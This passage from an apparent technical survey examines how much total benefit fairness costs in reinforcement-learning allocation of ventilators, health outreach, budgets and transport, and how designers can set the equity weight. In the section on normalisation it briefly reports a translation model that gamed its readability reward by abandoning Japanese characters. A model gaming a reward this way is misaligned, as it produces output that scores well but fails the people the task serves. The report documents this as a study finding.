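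Equity reduces total benefit by the largest percentage when one person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little. Suppose a divisible dose of a drug would give one patient 100 units of benefit or another patient 1 unit. The maximum total is 100, reached by giving the first patient the whole dose. Nash welfare splits the dose equally, for a total of 50.5, which is 49.5% below the maximum. Maximin on the benefits themselves gives each patient 0.99 units of benefit, for a total 98% below the maximum.

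The other main assumption is that the set of possible benefits is *convex*, meaning that if two allocations are possible, so is any weighted average of them. Without it, the share of total benefit lost can be arbitrarily close to 100%. If the only options are (100, 0), (0, 100) and (1, 1), both Nash welfare and maximin select (1, 1), which loses 98% of the total. If the system can toss a coin between the first two and the designer scores average returns, each person expects 50 and nothing is lost. The bounds therefore apply when welfare is computed from average returns, because random choice makes the set of average returns convex. They are not guaranteed to hold when the designer wants every run to be fair and the resources are indivisible, as ventilators are.

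### Prices in simulated tasks

Measured losses in total benefit are often far below these limits, but they vary greatly with the task. Researchers tested both DECAF and GIFF on the earlier example of a single job, where every handover takes one idle step, with four agents and 100 steps. If one agent keeps the job for the whole run, the total is 100. If the agents hand it over after every step of work, half the steps are idle and the total is 50. If they instead take one long turn each, every agent gets 24 units and the total is 96. Equality can therefore reduce the total by 50% or 4%, depending on how often the agents hand over the job.

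Kumar and Yeoh found that all three versions of DECAF came close to the solution that loses less total benefit. Their totals were between 95.8 and 96.3, and the worst-off agent received about 22 units. A competing method, FEN, had a total of 99.9 but left the worst-off agent with nothing. GIFF also came close to 96 for some settings of its two parameters. Even the 4% loss arises only because fairness is required within each run. Drawing lots once at the start for all 100 steps would give each agent 25 units on average without reducing the total.

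Equality reduced total benefit much more in a task where a decision-maker gives one item per step to one of five agents. The item is worth 0.2 units to the decision-maker if agent 1 gets it, 0.4 if agent 2 does, and so on up to 1 for agent 5. Over 100 steps, always choosing agent 5 yields 100 units and equal shares yield 60. At the settings that Kumar and Yeoh selected, DECAF's totals were between 58 and 64, roughly 36% to 42% below the maximum. No schedule can avoid most of this loss, because each item given to agent 1 yields a fifth of what it would have yielded if given to agent 5.

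In another task, agents collect parts and assemble them into units. The policy with the greatest total benefit was already almost the best for Nash welfare and the generalized Gini function, so giving up some of that total could improve either measure only a little.

The amount of total benefit lost in pursuing equity also depends on the learning method. In a version of the job task where agents must first walk across a grid to the job, DECAF's split version produced a total benefit of 88.6, with 18.1 going to the worst-off agent. The fair-only version, which keeps an existing benefit estimator, produced a total of 61.7, with 13.1 going to the worst-off agent. Outcomes were more equal under the fair-only version, but every agent could have received more. Imperfect learning, rather than equality, therefore caused much of its lost benefit.

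A ridesharing experiment similarly showed that a designer can give up total benefit without making the outcome fairer. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (GIFF) simulated 1,000 vehicles serving real requests from a morning in Manhattan, and measured how evenly the system served different routes and divided trips among drivers. Raising the fairness weight in GIFF kept making drivers' trips more equal. With one variant of an earlier method, a high weight eventually made them less equal than they were with no fairness adjustment.

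### Homelessness and the choice of denominator

The same researchers tested GIFF on records of 13,940 households that had sought help with homelessness. It assigned each household to one of four services: emergency shelter, transitional housing, rapid rehousing or prevention. The number of places in each service matched the historical total. A statistical model had estimated each household's probability of becoming homeless again under each service. In each of 38 experiments, the researchers grouped households by a different characteristic, such as race, family size or disability, and tried to equalise the groups' average probabilities.

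GIFF reduced the Gini coefficient between groups by 60% for 90% of these characteristics. The researchers reported results for different limits on the price of fairness, which they define differently, as total re-entries with the fairness adjustment divided by total re-entries without it. A price of 1.05 means 5% more households become homeless again.

This number is not comparable with the 2011 measure. Suppose 300 of 1,000 households would become homeless again under the most efficient policy. A value of 1.05 means that the fairer policy would raise this to 315, so the number who stay housed would fall from 700 to 685. The fairer policy is 5% worse if we count failures and 2.1% worse if we count successes. Reporting the number of households affected would be clearer than either percentage.

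The Gini coefficient of a harm can also fall when every group becomes worse off. If two groups have re-entry probabilities of 20% and 40%, their Gini coefficient is 0.167. If both probabilities rise by 5 percentage points, it falls to 0.143. This effect is too small to explain a 60% reduction in the coefficient when total re-entries rise by only a few per cent, but a designer should still check whether the worse-off group improved.

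Some results cannot be used to calculate how much total benefit was lost for equity. The AI Economist, presented by Salesforce researchers in 2020, learned tax rates for a simulated economy whose workers were also learning. Its reward multiplied productivity, the total income, by equality, which was 1 minus the Gini coefficient times n/(n − 1). This reward is the limiting Gini penalty described earlier, which for two people amounts to maximin. A rise in the score does not show whether total income rose or fell. If productivity falls by 10% and equality rises by 30%, the score still rises by 17%.

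### Outreach to patients with diabetes

Killian, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *New Approach to Equitable Intervention Planning to Improve Engagement and Outcomes*, measured the extra resources equity requires instead of the benefit lost. They simulated a digital health programme for people with type 2 diabetes, in which coaches can contact only a limited number of patients each month. Contact makes patients less likely to drop out and, if they respond, more likely to have blood sugar below a target level three months later.

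The researchers divided patients into six groups by age and gender and compared several policies. One used a Whittle index to maximise total benefit. Two others divided the monthly budget between the groups, one by maximin and the other by Nash welfare, and then planned within each group. Two simpler policies, meant to resemble current practice, contacted patients whose blood sugar was too high, one at random and the other in turn.

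With data based on US insurance claims, maximin reduced the Gini coefficient between groups to almost a quarter of its level under the Whittle policy, and only slightly fewer patients reached the target. The difference in staff time was larger. For 200 of 300 patients to reach the target within a year, the programme needed about 30 contacts a month under the Whittle policy or Nash welfare, but 45 under maximin. Making up a small loss of benefit can therefore require 50% more resources, probably because each extra contact brings less improvement. The policies that resembled current practice needed up to 100 contacts, so a programme that switched from one of them to maximin would become both fairer and more efficient.

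Killian and colleagues also tested a case designed to make maximin do badly, changing the data so that contact barely helped one of the groups. Maximin kept assigning contacts to that group because it remained the worst-off, so the other five groups lost contacts that would have helped them. Nash welfare resulted in as many healthy patients as the Whittle policy and was more equal than every policy except maximin.

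These losses in total benefit depend on how differently the groups respond to contact. The study involved no real patients, and the researchers had to partly assume these differences. In the main simulation, responding to a coach raised the monthly chance of reaching the target by 25% for patients aged 30 to 44, 50% for those aged 45 to 54, and 75% for those aged 55 to 64. Wider differences would probably have increased the losses.

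### A health budget in Thailand

*Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Songserm, Pitakaso and colleagues, 2026) claims the largest gain in both total benefit and equity. Its system divides the budget of Thailand's Health Region 10, home to 4.6 million people, among nutrition, mental health, risky behaviour and accident prevention. One part sets the budget each quarter, and four others choose programmes within each area.

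The system aims to avert as many disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) as possible, to avert as many as possible per baht, and to keep the Gini coefficient of health gains across five socioeconomic groups low. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Because the Gini coefficient measures gains rather than levels of health, a score of zero would mean that every group improved by the same amount, so existing differences in health would remain.

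Training produced 127 policies, none of which was better than another on all three objectives. The researchers recommend one of them as a compromise. The next table compares it with other policies over five simulated years.

| Policy | DALYs averted | Gini coefficient | Cost (billion baht) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical policy | 631,842 | 0.243 | 18.3 |
| Expert committee | 732,158 | 0.209 | 19.2 |
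| Recommended compromise | 847,293 | 0.187 | 18.7 |
| Same system, trained for health alone | 821,457 | 0.314 | about 19.9 |
| Most DALYs averted per baht | 872,000 | – | 17.1 |
| Most DALYs averted | 912,000 | – | 23.4 |

The compromise averts 34.1% more DALYs than historical policy and distributes the gains more equally. Songserm and colleagues conclude that equity improved with no loss of overall health, and that the trade-off in this region is less severe than standard methods imply.

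Their other results suggest a trade-off between equality and total health benefit. The most equal policy, with a Gini coefficient of 0.132, averted 16.3% fewer DALYs than policies that targeted people at high risk, which had a Gini coefficient of 0.247. The policy that averted the most DALYs per baht averted about 25,000 more DALYs than the compromise policy and cost 1.6 billion baht less. If neither of these two policies beats the other on all three objectives, the compromise must be the more equal one, and the region would give up 2.8% of the health gain and spend 9% more money for that added equality. The policy that averted 912,000 DALYs is a poor benchmark because its budget is 25% larger.

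All these figures are simulated, including the result for historical policy. The simulator contains 460,000 artificial people, which the researchers call a 1% sample of the population, although it is 10%. When they tested it on three past programmes, its predictions differed from the observed effects by 8% to 17%. These errors are as large as the trade-offs being measured, so they could change the comparison between policies unless they affect every policy equally.

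### What the Thai pilot observed

The pilot had a non-randomised comparison group. From January to December 2023, officials in Yasothon, a province of 547,000 people, adapted and carried out the system's quarterly plans. The neighbouring province of Roi Et, with 1.3 million people, continued as before. Songserm and colleagues say the two provinces have the same regional governance, but they do not list Roi Et among the five provinces in Health Region 10.

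| Measure | Yasothon | Roi Et | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in composite health score (points) | +23.1 | +2.4 | +20.7 |
| DALYs averted per million baht | 42.8 | 34.1 | +8.7 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.203 | 0.261 | −0.058 |

The headline improvement of 23.1 points is the change in Yasothon alone. Subtracting the change in Roi Et reduces it to 20.7 points. The composite score mixes health outcomes, such as traffic deaths, with measures of activity, such as how many people the programme screened for depression. Screening showed the largest relative improvement of the four areas.

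The comparison has only one province in each group, so it cannot separate the system's effect from that of anything else that happened in only one of them, such as a change of leadership or extra attention from researchers. Songserm and colleagues write that the pilot followed validation in the simulator, but that validation partly used outcomes from 2023, the year of the pilot, so the order of events is unclear.

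The evidence on equity is also hard to interpret. In Yasothon, health improved slightly more in the richest fifth of the population (24.7%) than in the poorest (21.3%). If the other three groups fell between these values, the Gini coefficient of the gains would be below 0.04. The reported 0.203 must therefore measure something else or contain an error. The researchers also report that 91% of stakeholders supported continuing the programme, but they based this figure on interviews with 34 people who ran it, not with residents.

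Even a flawless pilot of this kind could not have measured how much total health benefit is lost for the sake of fairness. Measuring that would have required a third province that followed the policy with the greatest expected health gain.

### When equity appears to be free

When a new policy improves both total health and equality, the most common reason is that the old policy was wasteful. If a region can avert a third more DALYs with nearly the same budget, almost any well-planned policy will beat current practice on both goals. But that improvement doesn't help in choosing between the best policies, because more equality may still mean less total health once the waste is gone.

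Poor training has the same effect. In the Thai study, the system trained for health alone averted 3.1% fewer DALYs than the compromise. It could in principle have learned the compromise policy, so its training must have fallen short. The small gain in survival from the ventilator study's fairness penalty may have the same explanation. An extra objective can sometimes help a system learn, but a designer could then use the same training method for a system meant to maximize only the total.

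In other cases, equity reduces the total benefit only slightly because many policies have nearly the same total. Suppose two districts share a budget of 100. The first gets a benefit of 4 times the square root of its share, and the second gets 3 times the square root of its share, so each additional unit of money adds less benefit than the last.

| Budgets | Benefits | Gap | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
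| 64 and 36 | 32.0 and 18.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 | 0% |
| 50 and 50 | 28.3 and 21.2 | 7.1 | 49.5 | 1% |
| 36 and 64 | 24.0 and 24.0 | 0 | 48.0 | 4% |

Closing the first half of the gap reduces total benefit by 1%, and closing the second half reduces it by another 3%. When total benefit is at its greatest, the last unit of money produces the same benefit in both districts, so moving a little barely changes the total. Moving more takes money from where it does more good to where it does less. Kumar and Yeoh observed a similar pattern in their simulations, where inequality began to fall before total benefit did as they raised the fairness weight.

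The first step toward equal benefits reduces the total only slightly only if returns diminish. If each unit of budget always brought 4 units of benefit in the first district and 3 in the second, every unit of budget moved to the second would reduce total benefit by 1 from the start, and equalizing the two districts' benefits would reduce it by 14%.

Equity reduces total benefit unless a fair policy achieves the greatest possible total. A fair policy can do so when people can pass benefits to one another without loss, because every division then has the same total. It can also do so when people are interchangeable and only their average returns matter, or when those who have least also gain most from the resource. In every other case, a fair policy has a lower total than the maximum, even if it is much better than the policy it replaces.

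To estimate the loss in total benefit from greater equity, researchers need to compare policies with the same budget and measure the loss from the greatest total that any method found, including methods designed for fairness. They also need several training runs for each policy, since a difference of 1% or 2% can easily come from chance.

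## How can the weight between the goals be set by calculation?

Even when researchers know how much each fairer policy reduces total benefit, they still have to choose a policy. In a reward with a fairness penalty, the trade-off weight λ determines that choice. Some methods calculate λ, and others let the designer choose it after training. Both are more useful than picking a number directly, because it is hard to tell from the number alone how much anyone values equity.

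### Why a raw weight reveals so little

In the running example, where the penalty is λ times the gap between two people, a weight of 0.1 selects X = (10, 2). If the designer starts recording total benefit in tens of units but still records the gap in single units, X scores 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, Y = (7, 4) scores 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, and Z = (5, 5) scores 1.0. The same weight now selects Z, the most equal allocation, even though no one's view of equity has changed.

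The right weight also depends on the discount factor. In the ventilator study, the discount factor is 0.95, so the penalty for a permanent imbalance adds up to 20 times the daily penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would add up to 100 times. A designer who raised the discount factor only to give future patients more weight would also make a permanent imbalance count five times as much relative to a life saved today.

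The weight also depends on how much each term varies between the options. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, studied a training method that generates several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the score is the sum of two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the correlation between the first reward and the learning signal is

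$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}$$

If two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights but standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the combined reward are 0.20 and 0.98, so the system learns almost entirely from the second.

Ichihara and colleagues trained language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. One model's average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It eventually stopped using Japanese characters, which avoided difficult Japanese words but defeated the purpose of translating. When they divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, readability rose only to 0.69, and accuracy rose slightly to 0.66.

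### What normalisation fixes and what it leaves arbitrary

*Normalisation* divides each term by its spread or rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The choice of units, such as recording benefits in tens, then no longer changes the result. But the spread depends on which outcomes the designer includes when measuring it.

Suppose the designer rescales both the total and the gap in the running example to run from 0 to 1, and gives them equal weight. The totals range from 10 to 12 and the gaps from 0 to 8. X scores 1 − 1 = 0, Y scores 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125, and Z scores 0 − 0 = 0, so Y is best. If the designer then adds a wasteful allocation, (2, 0), the totals range from 2 to 12, and the scores become 0 for X, 0.525 for Y and 0.8 for Z. The new allocation scores lowest, but adding it changes the best option from Y to Z.

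*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales each return using the lowest and highest values seen during training. The meaning of a weight therefore depends partly on how badly the system performed while learning.

Normalisation can also remove information the designer wanted to keep. Suppose a health programme measures benefit in healthy days, and outcomes vary five times as much in one district as in another. Dividing by the spread makes a healthy day in the second district count five times as much as one in the first. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proves that normalising each objective separately changes the effective weights whenever the spreads differ and more than one objective has a positive weight. It instead applies the weights first and then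 normalises the combined score, which preserves the ratios between the weights. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) similarly divides all the terms by the same number.

These papers and Ichihara and colleagues recommend opposite procedures, but for different situations. If the entries are already in a common unit, such as survivors, normalising them separately distorts them. If they are scores with arbitrary scales, such as readability and accuracy, leaving them unnormalised gives the most influence to whichever score varies most. Total benefit and a measure of inequality usually have no common unit, so the designer of a fairness penalty is in the second situation even when every individual benefit is measured in the same way.

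Maximin has no weight to rescale, but it is still sensitive to the scale of the rewards. *MPO* (2025) points out that if one reward is always the lowest, it largely determines the policy. This is correct if the reward belongs to a person who really is worst off, but a mistake if the reward is lowest only because that person's benefits are recorded in larger units, which give smaller numbers.

### Sweeping the weight

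Many designers try a range of weights and compare the results, as Li and colleagues did before choosing the turning point at λ = 1000. Units matter less with this method, because the designer chooses between outcomes and uses λ only to produce them.

The choice of weights to try still matters. In the running example, the best allocation changes only at λ = 0.2 and λ = 1/3, so a designer who tried 0, 0.5 and 1 would see X and Z but not Y. In a real problem, each weight requires its own training run, and chance differences between runs can look like effects of the weight.

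Some compromises can't be selected by any weight. Suppose the options are X, Z and (7.5, 3), which has a total of 10.5 and a gap of 4.5. This third option scores higher than Z only when λ is below 0.11 and higher than X only when λ is above 0.43, so it never scores highest. A designer might still prefer it, for example if any gap above 5 were unacceptable and Z's total were too low.

### Replacing the weight with a constraint

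The designer can maximise one goal and set a limit for the other, such as a floor that nobody may fall below. The system then searches for the weight, called a *Lagrange multiplier* (μ), that meets this limit.

Suppose the worse-off person in the running example must receive at least 4. That is the second person in X and Y, and in Z the two are equal, so the system can maximise

$$u_1 + u_2 + \mu\,(u_2 - 4)$$

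The system starts with μ = 0 and, after each round of learning, adds 0.1 times the shortfall from the floor. It first selects X, which leaves the second person 2 units short, so μ rises to 0.2. X is still best at 0.2 and 0.4, so μ rises to 0.6. At 0.6, X scores 10.8, Y scores 11 and Z scores 10.6, so the system switches to Y. Y meets the floor exactly, so μ stops changing.

If the designer measured total benefit in units of ten, μ would settle at a different value but the system would still choose Y. The floor also has a meaning people can discuss, such as a minimum survival rate. Choosing the floor is still an ethical judgement, and a sufficientarian one.

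The multiplier μ shows how much the total falls for each unit the floor rises. Y is best when μ is between 0.5 and 1, because raising the worse-off person from 2 to 4 reduces the total by 0.5 for each unit they gain, and raising them from 4 to 5 reduces it by 1. If the designer set the floor at 6, which no option reaches, μ would grow without limit and the total would stop influencing the choice. If μ keeps rising, then, the floor may be impossible to meet.

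The multiplier, like λ, is a weight in a weighted sum, so adjusting it cannot lead to the compromise (7.5, 3) either. With a limit of 5 on the gap, the search would alternate between X and Z. Choosing X in 62.5% of runs and Z in the rest would meet the limit on average, with an average total of 11.25, but the gap would still be 8 in most runs. This is acceptable only if fairness does not have to hold in each run.

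*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* notes that normalising objectives separately also changes their size relative to the constraint terms, so the multiplier on those terms more easily outweighs objectives with a large spread.

### A set of policies for every p

A designer can also prepare several policies and choose between them later. The difficulty is keeping the set small without leaving out anything important. For power means, Kim and colleagues give a method in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*. The designer picks an *approximation factor* α between 0 and 1 (unrelated to α-fairness), and the method builds a set of policies called a *portfolio*. For every p from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy in the portfolio is guaranteed to score at least α times the best possible score. The method works for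 both the average welfare of returns and the welfare of average returns.

In the running example, Z scores 5 at every p, while the best possible score rises from 5 under maximin to 6 under the mean. A portfolio containing only Z therefore achieves a factor of 5/6, or about 0.833.

For N people, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Start at p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α) and find the best policy there. This policy is good enough for every lower p as well, including maximin.
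2. Set a to the current p and b to 1. If the policy's score at a is at least α times the best possible score at b, the policy is good enough for the whole interval, and b becomes the next p.
3. Otherwise, find the best possible score at the midpoint, q. If the policy's score at a is at least √α times that score, move a up to q. If not, move b down to q. Then repeat the test in step 2.
4. Find the best policy at the new p, and continue until p reaches 1.

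The test in step 2 uses only the two ends of the interval because a power mean never decreases as p increases. For any p between a and b, the policy's score is at least its score at a, and the best possible score is at most the best possible score at b.

With α = 0.85, the running example starts at p₀ = −4.27, where Z is best. Z does not cover everything up to p = 1, because its score of 5 is less than 0.85 × 6 = 5.1. The search then tries the midpoints −1.63, −0.32, 0.34 and 0.67, where the best possible scores are 5.00, 5.23, 5.36 and 5.50. Z passes the stricter √α test at the first three and fails at the fourth, so b moves down to 0.67. Z now covers the remaining interval, since 5 is more than 0.85 × 5.50 = 4.68. At p = 0.67 the best policy is X, which scores 5.50 and so covers everything up to 1, giving a portfolio of Z and X.

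The √α test limits how many policies the method can add. Whenever b moves down, the best possible score at b is more than 1/√α times the current policy's score. Each new policy, except perhaps the last, therefore corresponds to a rise of at least this factor in the best possible score. Over the whole range of p, that score can rise by at most κ, the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. If the search takes K steps to reach p = 1, then

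$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\right)^{K-1} \le \kappa, \qquad \text{so} \qquad K \le 1 + \frac{2\ln \kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

The portfolio therefore needs at most on the order of ln κ / ln(1/α) policies. With κ = 10 and α = 0.9, this allows about 45 policies. The bound does not depend on the number of people, which has very little effect on how many optimisation problems the method has to solve.

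### How many policies were enough

Kim and colleagues needed far fewer policies than the bound allows. For each portfolio, the next table shows the lowest share of the best possible score it achieved across a fine grid of values of p.

| Policies in the portfolio | Disaster simulation | Maternal health calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.982 |
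| 5 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| 6 | – | 0.999 |
| 7 | – | 1.000 |

In the disaster simulation, an agency distributes aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods that differ in income, population density and distance from critical infrastructure. The health data come from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends mothers weekly automated voice messages about health. Health workers can also call a limited number of women each week to keep them engaged. Kim and colleagues used records of 2,100 women from January 2022 and simulated 12 weeks of calls, with reward functions that favoured different social groups. Choosing values of p at random did less well, reaching 0.888 with four policies in the disaster simulation and 0.953 with seven in the health data.

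"Best possible" here means best among the existing policies the method chose from, 10,000 for the disaster and 200 for the health calls. A score of 1.000 means that no other policy in the set did noticeably better at any p, but a policy outside the set might have.

The disaster simulation also treats each group of neighbourhoods as one entry, although the groups' populations range from 36 to 2,782. No choice of p corrects for this difference. Even at p = 1, the utilitarian end of the range, a resident of the smallest group has 77 times the influence of a resident of the largest.

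Finding the best policy in a finite set takes little compute, but in a full learning problem each step of the search could require a new training run. The search took 43 steps for the four disaster policies and 69 for the seven health policies. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested a shortcut with a fixed number of steps, which repeatedly adds a policy at the midpoint of the interval that seems worst covered. It reached 0.921 with four steps in the disaster simulation and 0.990 with seven in the health data, but it has no guarantee.

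The main method's guarantee also depends on the system finding the best policy at each p. In a third test, a simulated taxi task, a portfolio built for α = 0.9 achieved only 0.87, probably because training was inexact. The task also violates the assumption of strictly positive rewards, since most moves earn nothing and a wrong pick-up loses 10 points.

A portfolio can score highly and still leave out a distribution that a decision-maker might want. In the running example, the portfolio of X and Z achieves 93% of the best possible score at every p, well above the required 85%, but it leaves out Y, the only compromise between (10, 2) and (5, 5). The programme's staff should therefore look at what each group receives and ask for a higher α if the policies differ sharply. For the health data, Kim and colleagues show the results of a portfolio of three policies by age and education.

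### Keeping what every Gini function could accept

Power means are only one family of welfare functions. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) filter policies without choosing a particular function. They add up the benefits from the lowest upwards, as in the earlier test for the more equitable allocation, and the running totals form the *Lorenz vector*. One allocation *Lorenz-dominates* another if its Lorenz vector is at least as large in every entry and larger in at least one.

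X, Y and Z have Lorenz vectors of (2, 12), (4, 11) and (5, 10), so none dominates another. A fourth allocation, (1, 9), would be Pareto-optimal because none of the other three gives the second person as much. But its Lorenz vector is (1, 10), which all three dominate. Every generalized Gini function would rank it last, so a designer can discard it without choosing weights.

The filter can still keep very unequal allocations. Michailidis and colleagues give the example of (8, 0) and (3, 4), whose Lorenz vectors are (0, 8) and (3, 7). Neither vector dominates the other, so the filter keeps (8, 0). The last entry of a Lorenz vector is the total, so the filter always keeps an allocation with a larger total than all the others, however unequal it is.

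A parameter, also called λ but unrelated to the trade-off weight, relaxes the fairness requirement. It mixes the sorted benefits, σ(v), with the Lorenz vector, L(v), and compares

$$\lambda\,\sigma(v) + (1-\lambda)\,L(v)$$

At λ = 0 this is ordinary Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1 it compares only the sorted benefits, so (4, 2) still dominates (1, 3), because 2 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 3. Between (5, 4) and (7, 1), the first has the higher minimum, so it dominates if its second entry, 9 − 4λ, is at least as large as the other's, 8 − λ, which is true up to λ = 1/3. Above that, neither dominates and the designer keeps both. Raising λ can add policies to the set but never remove them.

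Michailidis and colleagues trained a single network that takes the desired benefit for each group as an input and learns by imitating the best runs so far. They tested it on planning a new transport line in Xi'an and Amsterdam, dividing residents into 2 to 10 groups by local house prices. In Xi'an, a similar network that aimed to find every Pareto-optimal policy produced fewer than ten policies with up to three groups, but more than sixty with ten groups. The basic Lorenz version produced fewer than ten regardless of the number of groups, which is few enough for a planner to compare.

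In one example, the system accepted a line at λ = 0 that gave three groups benefits of (52, 61, 47), in ten-thousandths of their travel demand. When the requirement was relaxed to λ = 1, the system also accepted a line with (33, 63, 50). The second line has a smaller total (146 instead of 160) and a lower minimum (33 instead of 47). It was accepted only because its best-served group gets 63 instead of 61. A designer who wants more options might do better to keep λ at 0 and look for more policies.

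### One network for every set of Gini weights

Siddique and colleagues, in their otter and abalone study, postpone the choice in another way. Their network takes the state and the Gini weights as input and predicts a vector of returns for each action. During training, the system draws weights at random and reuses each recorded experience with many different weights. After training, the designer can enter a set of weights and get a policy without training again. DECAF's split version also lets designers change β after training, but its fairness measure stays fixed.

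In all three simulated tasks, these networks had higher Gini scores than methods that aim for a wide range of Pareto-optimal policies. The comparison favours these networks because the researchers averaged over all the policies each method learned. A method that deliberately includes unequal policies will have a lower average even if it also learned a very fair one.

There is also little evidence that one network adapts to new preferences. In the otter task, the researchers tested weights of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) that the network had not seen in training. The first and third are the same preference once sorted, and equal weights give the mean. With n groups, a designer also has to choose n − 1 separate weights, while power means need only a single p.

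### Steering a trained policy

The last option is to leave a trained policy unchanged and adjust its choices as it runs. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* trains a second network, using recorded runs of the existing policy, to estimate how much each action would improve welfare given what everyone has received so far. The adjusted probability of an action is proportional to

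$$\pi(a \mid s)\, e^{\lambda f(a)}$$

where π is the original policy, f(a) is the action's normalised welfare score and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. At λ = 0 nothing changes. Suppose the original policy takes a fairer action 20% of the time and a less fair one 80% of the time, and their scores are +1 and −1. The fairer action's probability rises to 40% at λ = 0.5 and 65% at λ = 1.

In theory, the designer can set the weight λ by limiting how far the new policy may depart from the old one on average, measured by KL divergence. The multiplier for this constraint then determines λ. The limit protects the original policy's performance, but it does not correspond to any particular level of fairness.

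Normalisation also causes a problem here, because the method rescales the scores at each step to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two actions, the scores are always +1 and −1, however large the difference in welfare, so the same λ makes the system intervene as strongly when a minor inconvenience is at stake as when a life is.

In the otter task, the adjusted policies protected the scarcer species better than the originals did. In a harder task with four crops, the adjustment did almost nothing for the crop with the lowest return. With the PPO algorithm, that crop's return rose only from 0.01 to 0.03, while the total rose from 700 to 804. Because the adjustment multiplies existing probabilities, it can do little when the original policy almost never takes the fairer action. Training with the Gini function from the start raised the lowest return to 52, with a total of 483.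 But this training was not reliable, since with another algorithm, A2C, it left the lowest return at zero.

### What calculation leaves open

Calculation can rule out wasteful policies and unequal ones that don't increase total benefit. It can reduce thousands of policies to a handful and show what each group would receive under them. But X, Y and Z all remain, and choosing between them requires a judgement about whether 2 more units for the worse-off person justify taking 3 from the better-off one. Choosing a floor, a normalisation range or a family of welfare functions still involves this judgement, but in a different form, which people can sometimes discuss more easily.

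A designer can also work backwards from a preferred allocation to the weight. Someone who prefers Y to the other two allocations has a trade-off weight between 0.2 and 1/3, even if they could not have named a number. Before using that weight, the designer has to decide whose preference counts.

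## Whose judgement should fix the weight?

No calculation can determine whose preferences should set the trade-off weight. The weight affects who goes without a ventilator or a health worker's call, so choosing it is both a moral and a political decision.

### Five possible judges

The philosopher John Harris favours ethical theory because a rationing rule needs reasons, and counting preferences doesn't provide any. He called the Moral Machine project, which collected 40 million online choices about whom a driverless car should spare, useless as a guide to policy. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, replies that philosophers disagree deeply about which theory is correct.

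Theory can also leave the weight undetermined. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists the welfare functions that satisfy a standard set of axioms under different assumptions about what we can compare between people. If we can compare only gains, only the sum satisfies the axioms. If we can compare only levels, the minimum and the maximum do. If we have a common scale with a meaningful zero, every power mean does, so the axioms do not determine the exponent p.

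Professional bodies can write guidelines before a crisis and base them on medical evidence. But medical training gives no special authority over moral trade-offs, and clinical language can hide those trade-offs. During the pandemic, British doctors who believed that age limits would be unlawful used "frailty" instead. Savulescu describes frailty as a proxy for the chance of survival and the length and quality of life.

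The public pays for most health systems, and anyone may one day need a ventilator, so the public's views have a claim to legitimacy. But people may answer surveys carelessly or with prejudice. The people directly affected know more about what a decision would mean for them, but they have a stake in the result, and some are too ill to take part or do not yet know they will need help.

Officials have legal authority, and voters or ministers can remove many of them. They can also choose from a portfolio of policies, or from a menu like the one in the Thai study. But they often leave the weight unstated. In 1995, an English court heard the case of Jaymee Bowen, a child whose health authority had refused to fund a second bone marrow transplant. The judge, Sir Thomas Bingham, wrote that a limited budget should go "to the maximum advantage of the maximum number of patients", which does not settle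 how much one child's need should count.

### Atkinson's parameter and the leaky bucket

Economists often measure concern for equality with a parameter, ε, that Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970. A higher ε means more concern for the worse-off. Atkinson's welfare function is the power mean with p = 1 − ε, so ε equals α in α-fairness.

Arthur Okun's *leaky bucket* (1975) gives this number a practical meaning. Someone carries money from a rich person to a poor one in a bucket that leaks. The more a person cares about equality, the larger the leak they will accept.

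Suppose the donor has 10 units of benefit and the recipient has 5. A small gain counts $2^{\varepsilon}$ times as much for the recipient, so the transfer is worthwhile if at least $1/2^{\varepsilon}$ of it arrives. The largest acceptable loss is therefore

$$1 - 2^{-\varepsilon}$$

| ε | Weight on the recipient's gain, relative to the donor's | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
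| 0.5 | 1.4 | 29% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 75% |
| 10.95 | about 1,980 | 99.95% |

A larger transfer narrows the gap as it proceeds, so the acceptable percentage loss is smaller. If ε = 1 and the donor gives up a whole unit, the product of their benefits must stay at 50 or more. The recipient must then end with at least 50/9, or 5.56, so no more than 44% of the unit can be lost.

### Estimates from surveys and policy

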